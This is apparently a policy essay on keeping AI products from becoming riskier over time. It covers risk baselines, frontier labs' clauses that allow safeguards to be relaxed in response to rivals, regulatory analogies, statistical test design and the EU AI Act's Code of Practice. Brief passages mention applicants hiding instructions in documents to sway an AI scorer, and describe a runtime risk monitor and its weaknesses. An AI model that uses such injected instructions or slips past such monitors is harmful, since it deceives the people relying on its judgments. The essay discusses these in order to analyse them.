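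OpenAI's rules leave some room for this kind of drift. The April 2025 edition of its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires a new assessment for incremental updates only if they bring unexpectedly large increases in capability. If a parent model has not crossed the High threshold, models derived from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a large increase. Full assessments are expensive, so skipping them for each small change is sensible, but a long series of small changes may go unexamined until the next major model. OpenAI then measures that model against fixed thresholds, which limits the drift.

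### Before AI or after it

Companies can also drift toward greater risk together. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, addresses this danger. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the available models that most enable harm. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies are inconsistent in saying which baseline they use.

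The choice of baseline can make a large difference. Suppose that an attack had a 2% chance of success before AI, that existing models have raised it to 10%, and that a new model would raise it to 11%. That is nine percentage points above the pre-AI baseline but only one point above the post-AI baseline. If the next company's model raises the chance to 12%, that company can also report an increase of one point, and so on for every company after it. Alaga and Chen see this danger in shifting to post-AI baselines. The Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep" and adds that one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everybody else.

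Alaga and Chen ask developers to say which baseline they use, to be more open about the factors behind the risk, and to prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. They do not ask developers to give up post-AI baselines. Disclosure would take little effort, and outsiders could at least stop comparing risk figures with different baselines. Reducing total risk is much harder because no single company controls it.

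A post-AI baseline is useful for measuring what difference a single release makes to the world as it is now. A pre-AI baseline would exaggerate how much blocking one product would protect people. But a post-AI baseline is a bad guide to whether the world has become too dangerous, and a constraint on worsening risk has to track both the effect of each release and the overall danger.

### When a rival's safeguards become the standard

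Some companies go further and allow themselves to lower their safeguards in response to a rival's conduct. Williams and colleagues read the thirteen safety frameworks that companies had published by October 2025 and found that at least six (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) refer to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

These references vary in strength. OpenAI's framework, like Anthropic's at the time, explicitly allowed the company to reduce safeguards. Google DeepMind may adjust its security if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. Meta applies its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". This could excuse a dangerous model whenever another model could be used to cause the same catastrophe, and Williams and colleagues find it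 unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. Microsoft considers what its model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and tools, which might include other models. Six is therefore a fair count of the references, but only some of the six companies have plainly reserved the right to weaken protections because a rival has done so.

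Google DeepMind also wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* still marks down the September version because that version formally allows Google DeepMind to justify a deployment by how little risk it adds relative to competitors.

The reasoning behind such clauses is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use another. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable. To rely on it, though, a company would have to verify three things in turn:

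1. The rival's model has crossed the relevant threshold of dangerous capability.
2. The rival's safeguards are weaker than its own.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

Companies struggle to measure their own models' capabilities, so they can easily misjudge a rival's. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a company may have only press releases and published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to compare. Overestimating the rival's model is the more dangerous error, because it lets the company wrongly excuse risks that its own product adds.

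Safeguards are harder still to judge from outside. Companies keep some of them secret, and outsiders can't detect all the rest, such as work done before release, from a model's answers. Two companies may also reach the same level of protection by different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well even their own safeguards work. A company that underestimates its rival's protections will again conclude too readily that it can relax. Competitive pressure biases both judgments toward that conclusion.

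The last step requires a company to decide what counts as a "meaningful" increase, which safeguards it can weaken without causing one, and by how much. The frameworks do not explain how companies would do any of this.

Even with perfect information, total risk from deliberate misuse stays level only if several conditions hold. Williams and colleagues name three for the case where the two models are equally capable: bad actors must know about the rival's riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and get no extra help from using both models together.

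The first two conditions are questionable. A man who wants to make a poison may know only the most famous chatbot, and give up when it refuses. If its maker then relaxes the filter because an obscure competitor has none, he gets his answer. Switching can also be hard when the alternative is a model he must download and run on his own expensive hardware. Williams and colleagues think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. An attacker could use one model for the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task and another for the parts the first refuses. A second permissive model may therefore add to the danger even where the first was already available.

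The argument fails for a simpler reason for accidents, where a model causes harm by behaving in ways nobody intended, such as giving bad health advice, encouraging delusions or assisting a suicide attempt. Nobody is looking for the most dangerous model, and the harm falls on whoever happens to be using the product. Suppose two chatbots have ten million users each, and one seriously harms 1 user in 100,000 while the other harms 1 in a million. Together they harm 110 people. If the safer company lowers its standard to match, the total becomes 200. The rival's poor record doesn't protect the safer company's users, so it can't justify exposing them to more risk.

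Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which such clauses could erode standards. If one company abandons a safeguard, several others could quickly drop theirs, so that the least responsible developer sets the industry's standard. Or each company could weaken its safeguards in small steps that look justified in isolation, so that total risk rises without anybody noticing. Their brief documents rights that companies have reserved but gives no example of a company using one, so the erosion is a reasoned prediction, not an observed trend.

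### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI spells out its version in most detail. The clause applies when another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability, the two levels at which OpenAI requires special safeguards, without protections comparable to OpenAI's own. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

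1. OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
4. It shares information to validate that claim.

The third condition keeps two companies that both follow this rule from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other. The one with stronger safeguards may only approach the other's level, and the one with weaker safeguards may not weaken them at all. But a developer with no such rule can keep cutting its safeguards, and the least careful company then sets the minimum. The rule lets other companies follow it down as long as their safeguards stay slightly stronger.

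OpenAI also sets itself a lower standard of proof on the most important point. It must rigorously confirm what the rival did, but only "assess" what its own change would do to the world. The Frontier Model Forum's summary of the clause applies the rigorous confirmation to the effect on overall risk, which would be stricter than what OpenAI wrote.

When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether the safeguards on any dangerous model are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments and public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI does not attach the four conditions to this ordinary review, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence how much protection OpenAI considers sufficient in the first place, and there would be no "adjustment" to announce.

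The clause on rivals still appears to be in force, though OpenAI is revising the *Preparedness Framework*, which contains it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 has no such clause, but it did not replace the older policy, which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company announced a rewrite of the older policy. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said most of the policy dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the new Astra model under the existing framework as the company's first with Critical cybersecurity capability, and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 edition. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new edition by early December 2026, and it has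 not said whether the clause will remain.

### How other fields fixed the baseline

Williams and colleagues find it unusual to measure a company's marginal risk against its competitors. They can't imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Other regulated industries have also had to choose baselines, which differ mainly in whether they can change and who may change them.

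Under the GAMAB principle, which European railways use, a new system only has to match the overall safety of an existing one, so a driverless metro might have a few more accidents at its doors if it has fewer collisions. The existing system can belong to another operator, so comparison with another company is normal in this field. But under the EU's regulation on railway risk assessment, Implementing Regulation 402/2013, a reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, must still qualify for approval today, and must have similar functions and operating conditions. An engineer cannot justify new signalling by pointing to an old installation that no authority would now accept. Applied to AI, the approval condition would rule out comparison with a rival whose safeguards are inadequate, which is the case OpenAI wrote its clause for.

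American clean-air law deals with drift directly. Where the air is already cleaner than national standards require, the Clean Air Act fixes a baseline concentration, generally at the time of the first permit application from a major new source of pollution, and caps the increase above it. The annual average for sulphur dioxide may rise by 2 micrograms per cubic metre in large national parks and similar areas and by 20 in most other places, but never above the national standard. The cap applies to the area as a whole, so a second plant can use only what the first has left.

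A similar limit on chatbots would stop the compounding early. If total risk could not rise more than 10% above a fixed baseline, the first release that added 5% would pass, but a second 5% increase would bring the total to 10.25% and fail. Regulators can express every factory's sulphur dioxide in the same unit and model how it spreads, but nobody can yet add one company's contribution to the risk of a cyberattack to another's. A shared cap would also favour established developers, who could use up the allowance and shut out a newcomer whose product was safer than any of theirs.

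The EU's Water Framework Directive forbids the deterioration of surface waters, which it sorts into five classes from high to bad based on separate quality elements such as fish and plants. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what "deterioration" means, after the environmental group BUND challenged German authorities' approval of plans to deepen the river Weser for larger container ships. The court held that a river deteriorates as soon as one quality element falls by one class, even if the river's overall class stays the same. If an element is already in the lowest class, any further decline counts. Governments must refuse a project that may cause deterioration unless it qualifies for an exemption, and they may weigh the public interest in the project only when deciding whether it does.

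The ruling corresponds to the strict reading of the non-aggravation constraint, under which a reduction in scams cannot offset an increase in suicides. But it allows an element to decline a long way within its class, much as an AI model can become steadily more capable of harm while its developer still rates it "High". The boundaries between classes stay fixed as the river gets worse, which limits the total decline. The Court also closed a loophole by protecting waters already in the worst condition. Without a similar rule for AI, a company whose product already had the worst rating could make it worse without breaking the constraint.

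Medical device regulation is the closest parallel to a rival-based rule, and it qualifies Williams and colleagues' remark that such comparisons are unusual. In the United States, most moderate-risk devices reach the market through the "510(k)" process, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally marketed, called the predicate, rather than proving from scratch that it is safe. The predicate may be a competitor's product and need not be the best one available. A newly cleared device can become the predicate for the next.

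Chains of predicates can grow long. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the predicates of a DePuy hip implant and found 95 devices spread over more than five decades. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in 2010, after registry data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan and colleagues, 2017) found that 61 mesh products descended from two devices that the FDA had cleared in 1985 and 1996. The maker of the 1996 device withdrew it in 1999, but its descendants stayed on sale. Randomised trials of the mesh products appeared a median of five years after clearance.

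These histories show that a series of plausible comparisons can lead to a design very different from anything doctors have tested in patients. They do not prove that each device was slightly riskier than the one before, as in the 5% example. Both studies also began with products that had caused trouble, so they don't show how many chains ended well, and many of the devices that the FDA clears this way are minor changes to products with a long record of safe use. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, nevertheless concluded that equivalence to an earlier device was a poor basis for judging safety, chiefly because nobody had systematically assessed the safety of the original devices. It recommended replacing the process, but the FDA has kept it.

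## Turning the requirement into a limit that can be tested

A regulator who has chosen a baseline still cannot test a chatbot against it. "No worse than the January version" does not settle what to count, in whose conversations, over what period, or how certain the answer has to be. Here is an invented specification for one risk of a medical chatbot:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Dangerous advice about medicine doses |
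| Measure | Share of answers that two pharmacists consider dangerous, without knowing which version wrote them |
| Population | Dose questions that real users asked last quarter, with users under 18 tested separately |
| Baseline value | 10 per 1,000, for the January version |
| Tolerance | 2 more per 1,000 |
| Confidence | 95% that the true increase is within the tolerance |
| Time window | Each quarter |
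| Events that trigger a new test | A new model, memory feature or set of hidden instructions; a new jailbreak; a change in who uses the product |

Test results can depend on how the company divides up its list of risks. If it lists "bad health advice" as a single risk, better answers about colds can hide worse answers about insulin. A more detailed list prevents this, but each extra risk needs its own test.

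Counting dangerous answers instead of injuries works as long as people act on the answers about as often as before. A friendlier chatbot might persuade more people to follow the same bad advice, and the count would not change.

The test questions should come from real users and keep their typing errors. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which trivial changes to the form of a request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. A test with neatly typed questions could therefore give the wrong result, and even a small edit to the chatbot's hidden instructions is a good reason to test again.

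The time window has to suit how often the harm occurs. If a chatbot normally contributes to four deaths a year, chance alone will produce eight or more in about one year in twenty, so a single bad year is weak evidence that the chatbot has become more dangerous. A longer window would give a clearer answer, but more people might die in the meantime.

### A separate limit for each risk

For risk *i* on day *t*, the sum of probabilities times harms is

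Rᵢ(t) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(t) × hᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ(t) is the probability of outcome *j* and hᵢⱼ is the harm it does. Each risk has its own baseline and tolerance, and the constraint becomes

Rᵢ(t) − Bᵢ ≤ Tᵢ for every risk *i*.

Suppose that over a year, a user of the medical chatbot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrong dose that causes two days of illness, and a 1 in a million chance of a fatal dose, which an analyst counts as 10,000 lost days. The minor errors add 0.0002 days to the risk and the fatal ones add 0.01, fifty times as much. Now suppose an update halves the minor errors but makes the fatal ones 10% more likely. A count of bad answers would show an improvement, since about half as many people would be harmed, but the risk would rise by about 9%.

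The looser reading of the constraint sets one limit on the total of all risks. Suppose an update prevents $30 million of fraud and causes two more deaths. If the analyst values a life at $10 million, total risk falls by $10 million and the update passes. Under separate limits, the update fails if two more deaths exceed the tolerance for deaths, however much fraud it prevents. A single total also requires a dollar value for a life, and a company that chooses this value can choose whether its update passes. Ziosi and colleagues note that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when they are used to compare different kinds of risk.

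Separate limits for each risk are harder to enforce fairly. If a regulator tests 20 independent risks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a chatbot that is no worse in any respect has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. The regulator can demand stronger evidence of each increase, but detecting real increases then takes larger samples.

A tolerance set as a percentage of the baseline fails for a new risk, because a percentage of zero is zero and no novel product could meet it. A new risk therefore needs a minimum threshold in absolute terms. One way to write it is

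Tᵢ = max(0.1 × Bᵢ, mᵢ)

so that the tolerance is 10% of the baseline or the minimum mᵢ, whichever is larger. The minimum also helps with risks that are nearly new, where even a doubling may add almost no harm.

A company could still add a hundred new risks, each just under its minimum. A cap on the total risk would prevent this. If the cap is added to the separate limits, it can only make the rule stricter, so it doesn't let a company offset an increase in one risk by reducing another.

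### Harm per chat and harm per day

Suppose an old chatbot gives 10 harmful answers per million chats and handles 100 million chats a day, which makes 1,000 harmful answers a day. Its replacement gives 6 per million but handles 300 million chats, which makes 1,800 a day. The new chatbot would meet a limit based on the old one's rate per chat but exceed a limit based on its daily total.

Whether people are worse off depends on what the additional 200 million chats replaced. If users previously got the same information from websites with 20 harmful answers per million, the old total, including those websites, was 5,000 a day, and the new chatbot has cut it to 1,800. If they would otherwise have asked nobody, there are 800 more harmful answers a day. The total stays the same if the chats replaced a source that gives 4 harmful answers per million. A company would need to survey its users to find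 out what they would have done without the chatbot, and they may not know.

Whether the limit should apply to the rate of harm per chat or to the total depends on who bears the risk. Someone who asks about a dose cares about the chance that the answer is wrong, so a rate per chat suits harms to users, at least if they don't chat much more than before. A pensioner who gets scam calls may never have used the chatbot, but her risk depends on how many scams it helps to produce, so the total suits harms to other people. The specification should fix the measure before the test, because otherwise the company can pick the one that lets it pass.

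### How many chats a test needs

Suppose testers run *n* trials and see no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. Testers can then be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if none produces a harmful answer, and about 47,000 if one does.

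Comparing two products takes more. The usual approximation for the number of chats with each product is

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.842 to an 80% chance of noticing a real increase. To tell a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000, testers need about 185,000 chats per product. This is a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase.

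Pharmacists can't read that many chats, so software has to make the first selection. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, then in 100,000 chats it will flag about 100 harmless answers and at most 10 or 20 harmful ones. Unless people check the flagged answers, the doubling from 10 to 20 will be very hard to detect.

Testers can save much more effort by sampling only the kinds of chats where harmful answers occur. If 1% of chats concern doses and all the harmful answers occur there, the two rates among those chats are 1 in 100 and 2 in 100, and about 1,800 dose chats per product are enough. This fails if the new version also gives harmful answers in conversations that nobody thought to sample.

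In these comparisons, a company passes unless the test detects an increase, so it can pass by testing too little. The specification in the table instead requires the company to show that any increase is within the tolerance. A chatbot exactly as safe as its baseline needs about 31,000 questions per version for an 80% chance of passing. For a harm that occurs in 1 chat in 10,000, with a tolerance of a tenth of that rate, it needs about 12 million chats per version. With zero tolerance, an equally safe chatbot would pass only one time in twenty, however large the sample. A regulator who wants proof of no worsening therefore has to set a tolerance above zero.

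Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a product that never changes has a 93% chance of failing at least once a year. *CENTRY* cites a monitoring method by Zhang and colleagues that limits false alarms even when testers check continually. The method combines many machine-made labels with a few that are known to be right.

### Certifying a failure rate

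Some failures are too rare to count. Levy and Perl propose a two-stage certificate for these. A public authority first fixes the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to, such as how much glare a camera must cope with. The developer then samples that range and calculates an upper bound on the true failure rate. The system passes if the bound does not exceed the acceptable rate. It must pass again after every material update, with the same acceptable rate and input range. To make this a non-aggravation test, the authority could set the acceptable rate at B + T. A regulator could repeat the test because it does not require access to the model's internal workings.

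For each input, a program called RoMA makes many slightly altered copies and records how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer on each one. The calculation assumes that these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. If they do, RoMA can work out how often a score would be high enough to count as a failure, even if none was in the sample.

RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact answer for small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons. For language models, the scores often don't follow the curve when the input contains typing errors, and in those cases the formal guarantee doesn't hold. Levy and Perl report that the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. That isn't close enough for the chatbot, because the test has to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000, and 0.17 points is 17 in 10,000.

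The worked example is an automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians, and it uses aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. It is a proof of concept, not a certificate for a real car. The final step uses Hoeffding's inequality, a conservative formula for the margin of error. To reduce that margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence, a developer would need about 2.3 billion billion images, which would take 73 years to test at a billion images a second. The example also compares a failure rate per image with a limit per hour, although a camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour. RoMA estimates only accidental failures, so a certificate would not cover failures that a user deliberately causes.

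### Comparing systems without knowing the right answer

MARIA, which Chen and colleagues designed for tasks without known right answers, measures risk separately on dimensions including safety, privacy, fairness and cost, and subtracts the old system's value on each from the new one's. Testers look at how consistently each system answers repeated or reworded questions, how well it does on tasks they can score, and how it fares against the other system in contests such as trying to change its opponent's mind. One system dominates the other only if it is no worse on any dimension the testers selected and better on at least one. Otherwise the two are "incomparable".

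This rule is close to the strict reading of the non-aggravation constraint, though a product identical to an existing one would meet the constraint without dominating it. Because the rule includes cost, a system that is safer but more expensive than another is incomparable with it.

Chen and colleagues tried part of the method on an organisation that has two people score each application and calls in a third if their scores differ too much. They replaced one of the two with an AI system and had it score each application ten times. Its scores were stable, but rewording affected them slightly more than the human scores. The AI system agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another. It saved time, but it may have slightly favoured large vendors, and applicants could try to manipulate their scores by hiding instructions in a document. By the dominance rule, the two systems are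 incomparable. Under the constraint, the AI system fails unless the tolerances cover the new weaknesses, which nobody can check because the published findings are in words, not figures.

The comparison also assumes that the human process is already acceptable, that the AI system did not learn to copy its faults, and that AI brings no new risk serious enough to overwhelm the existing safeguards. The last assumption is much of what the constraint is supposed to test.

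### Modelling harm that depends on attackers

The harm from a cyberattack depends on what criminals do with a model, which no sample of its answers can show. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate it for ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure. For each kind, the expected harm in a year is

number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

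They calculate what AI adds to each kind of attack and sum the results.

For phishing, the baseline is 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 per success, or $80 billion a year. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, if open to the public, would add 20% more attempts and that 12% of these would succeed, adding $19.2 billion. Over all ten kinds, the model would add $67.9 billion a year to a baseline of $500 billion. If only vetted customers could use it, it would add $0.32 billion. They compare these figures with the $1 billion damage threshold in a Californian law's definition of catastrophic risk, although the law counts a single incident and the estimate covers a whole year.

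The method makes every assumption visible, and many are weak. Apart from the total baseline, Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves to illustrate the method. The baseline has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate leaves out any benefit AI gives defenders, and it applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If existing phishers' success rate also rose from 10% to 12%, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion.

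The finding that public access adds more than $1 billion holds under any one of these corrections, but the finding that vetted access adds less than that is much less robust. Vetted access would stay below $1 billion only if safeguards cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, and Anterola and colleagues say that only independent audits could show whether any real vetting scheme does so.

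They give no number for biological weapons because sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that the attempts, the success rate and the casualties are all hypothetical, and there is no record of outcomes to check an estimate against. They can only divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the stages' probabilities.

Whether a model passes can depend on how the tolerance is expressed. Suppose a group has a 25% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out the rest. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 0.025%, which a perfect planning assistant would raise to 0.1%. This is a fourfold increase but less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a limit on the ratio could block a model that a limit on the difference would allow. If a successful attack would kill a million people, the increase amounts to 750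 expected deaths per attempt. It is therefore safer to set the tolerance in expected deaths than in either form of probability.

### Keeping a product within a risk budget

Such an estimate describes one model at one time. *CENTRY* proposes a monitor that keeps estimating risk while the product is in use. The training data, the hardware and the model each have a risk budget, and the three add up to a total budget. The monitor has access only to the AI system's inputs and outputs. It predicts the next exchange, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates its estimate of the risk from each source. It can then intervene, for instance by restricting computing power or changing the model's configuration. The aim is to keep risk within each budget throughout a stated future period with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance of a breach. This is close to a continuing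 duty with a stated confidence level.

The mathematical guarantees require strong assumptions, including that interventions work often enough. If a failed intervention can let risk grow by 3 units and a successful one cuts it by 1, at least 75% must succeed to guarantee that risk does not grow on average. The limit on detection time assumes that the size of the change is already known, but in practice it would have to be estimated. Even then, if the expected delay is at most 10 days, the guarantee at 95% confidence is only that the change will be detected within 200 days.

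The budgets also divide risk by source, not by type of harm, so a chatbot could stay within all three while scams fell and suicides rose. The monitor chooses interventions by minimising a weighted sum that includes budget overruns and a penalty for intervening. This makes staying within budget one goal among several, and the monitor will allow a small overrun if the penalty for intervening is large enough.

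### Capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk

AI companies mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of performance on dangerous tasks that trigger extra safeguards, and seldom set limits on harm itself. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this approach with that of industries that limit risk directly, such as aviation with its one-in-a-billion rule. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Neither nuclear engineers nor AI developers can wait for disasters to happen in order to measure how often they occur. Nuclear engineers can instead trace an accident back to the equipment failures that would cause it and combine their probabilities, but AI developers have few measured failure rates to combine.

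A model's capability shows what someone could do with it, but not how many people will try, which safeguards will stop them or how much damage the rest will do. Anterola and colleagues estimate that the same model adds about 200 times as much cyber harm with public access as with vetted access.

They nevertheless propose a capability threshold for cyberattacks, because outsiders could check it. Testers would give the model a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack and a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The model would need extra safeguards once it completed the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model before 2026 had completed it. Mythos Preview did so in 6 runs out of 10 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 out of 10.

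This threshold is simple but noisy. To keep it from depending on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, but with the interval they use, a single success is enough. A model that succeeds one time in ten also has a 35% chance of failing ten runs in a row. The threshold does not match their own harm figures either. In the same calculation, a publicly available model that never completes the attack still adds $49.9 billion in harm a year, because most of the harm comes from phishing and other simple crimes.

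Companies also set their thresholds differently. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having High cyber capability, added safeguards and started a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

For AI systems that automate AI research, Anterola and colleagues think modeling the harm is infeasible, so they propose a limit on the speed of progress. A model crosses the threshold if it causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. They measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview came out at 2.7 times the trend. The trend has to come from a fixed period, because if developers kept updating it, it would include the acceleration and hide it. The limit also works only in retrospect, because a model's score reflects progress made before that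 model could help with research.

These thresholds would miss many everyday harms. An update can make a chatbot too agreeable without making it any better at biology, hacking or AI research. Testers would have to find that harm by counting dangerous answers.

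## Which existing laws impose such a requirement

No law in the table below imposes the whole non-aggravation constraint, but several impose part of it. A law that imposed all of it would bind everyone who sells an AI product, compare the product's risk with a baseline, keep applying after release, and cover products already on sale.

| Law | Whom it binds | Baseline | After release | Products already on sale |
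|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | A handful of developers | Only to decide exemptions | Yes | Yes, by August 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | None | Yes, from December 2027 | Only after a significant design change |
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines | None | Yes | Yes |
| EU ban on "nudification" | Providers and deployers | None for the system | Yes | Yes |
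| New York law on chatbots and minors | Operators of AI companions | None | Yes | Yes |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services for sharing content, and search engines | None | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | The largest developers | Non-AI sources, for dangerous information | Partly | Partly |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software companies | What the public may expect | While the maker controls the product | No |

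### The most capable models

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

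A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details, though developers may comply in other ways. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on systemic risk, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It divides each main risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and adds a safety margin. It may release the model, or keep it on sale, only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict access, or withdraw the model.

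This is a limit on absolute risk, and the company chooses where to set it. A model could be twice as dangerous as its predecessor and still be acceptable if it stayed within the same tier.

The Code is stronger on what happens after release. A company must monitor its model until retiring it, and must update its report to the AI Office (the Commission body that enforces these rules) when something materially undermines its reasons for calling the risks acceptable. This may be a near miss or a change in how people use the model, so a jailbreak that spreads among users could require a new assessment even if the company had changed nothing. If the company changes the model enough to require an updated report, it must finish a full assessment before releasing the change. The most capable models also need a new report every six months.

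The Code covers few companies and a narrow set of harms. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would bind only about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations could capture hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to limit the rules to the most advanced ones. The Code applies to models, not to the products that other companies build with them, and it counts a risk as systemic only if the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Dangerously wrong advice about insulin probably doesn't qualify, because less capable models can give it too.

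One exemption uses other companies' models as the baseline. A developer need not protect a model against theft if it is less capable than a model anyone can download. The argument that the risk would exist anyway is sound here, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. The argument is weaker if the stolen model is worse overall but better at one dangerous task.

### "Similarly safe or safer"

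The Code comes closest to a non-aggravation test when it sets out how much outside scrutiny a model needs. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk by comparing it with a "safe reference model". To serve as the reference, a model has to meet three conditions:

1. It went on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025, or its developer has fully assessed it, found its risks acceptable and reported this to the AI Office.
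2. The company making the comparison knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model passes if the company

1. foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about,
2. finds that the model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error, and
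3. knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

The company may ignore small gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk, but it has to leave a wide safety margin for what it does not know.

If a model passes, the company need not have independent evaluators test it for that risk before release, give such evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the model passes for every risk the company has identified, the company may also skip the six-monthly updates. It must still assess the model, monitor it and report serious incidents.

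A smaller, cheaper version of a company's flagship model should pass easily. An update that makes a chatbot more agreeable is a harder case, because its benchmark scores might not change. The update would fail only if the company knew of a change in the model's tendencies that could foreseeably make it more manipulative, and a company that had not looked for such a change could honestly say it knew of none.

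The test has nearly the same form as R(t) − B ≤ T, with the reference model as the baseline and a "material" increase as the limit. It applies to each risk separately, so a company cannot offset more help for hackers with less help for poisoners. But a model that fails the test loses only its exemptions. The company may still sell it, no matter how much worse it is than the reference, if it finds the risks acceptable and goes through the full procedure.

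The requirement to know the reference model well is useful because it normally limits a company to comparisons with its own models. To know another company's model well enough, it would need the model's parameters and all the other information required for a full assessment. OpenAI therefore could not use a secretive rival's weak safeguards to show that its own model was similarly safe.

The starting point is weaker because a model released before July 2025 can be a reference even if nobody ever assessed it under the Code. The FDA's chains of medical devices similarly began with products whose safety nobody had systematically checked. Small increases in risk might also accumulate if a model that skipped outside evaluation can become the reference for the next one, since each model could be slightly riskier than the last and still count as similarly safe. Whether the Code allows this is unclear.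 It requires a reference model to have completed the "full" assessment and elsewhere treats the skipped steps as parts of that assessment, which suggests that such a model cannot be a reference, but the AI Office could read the rule more generously.

A reference model can also lose its status, for instance after a serious accident. The company then has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped, and it can keep selling the newer model in the meantime.

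### Older high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, score borrowers or control medical devices. Their providers will have to manage risks throughout a system's life. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

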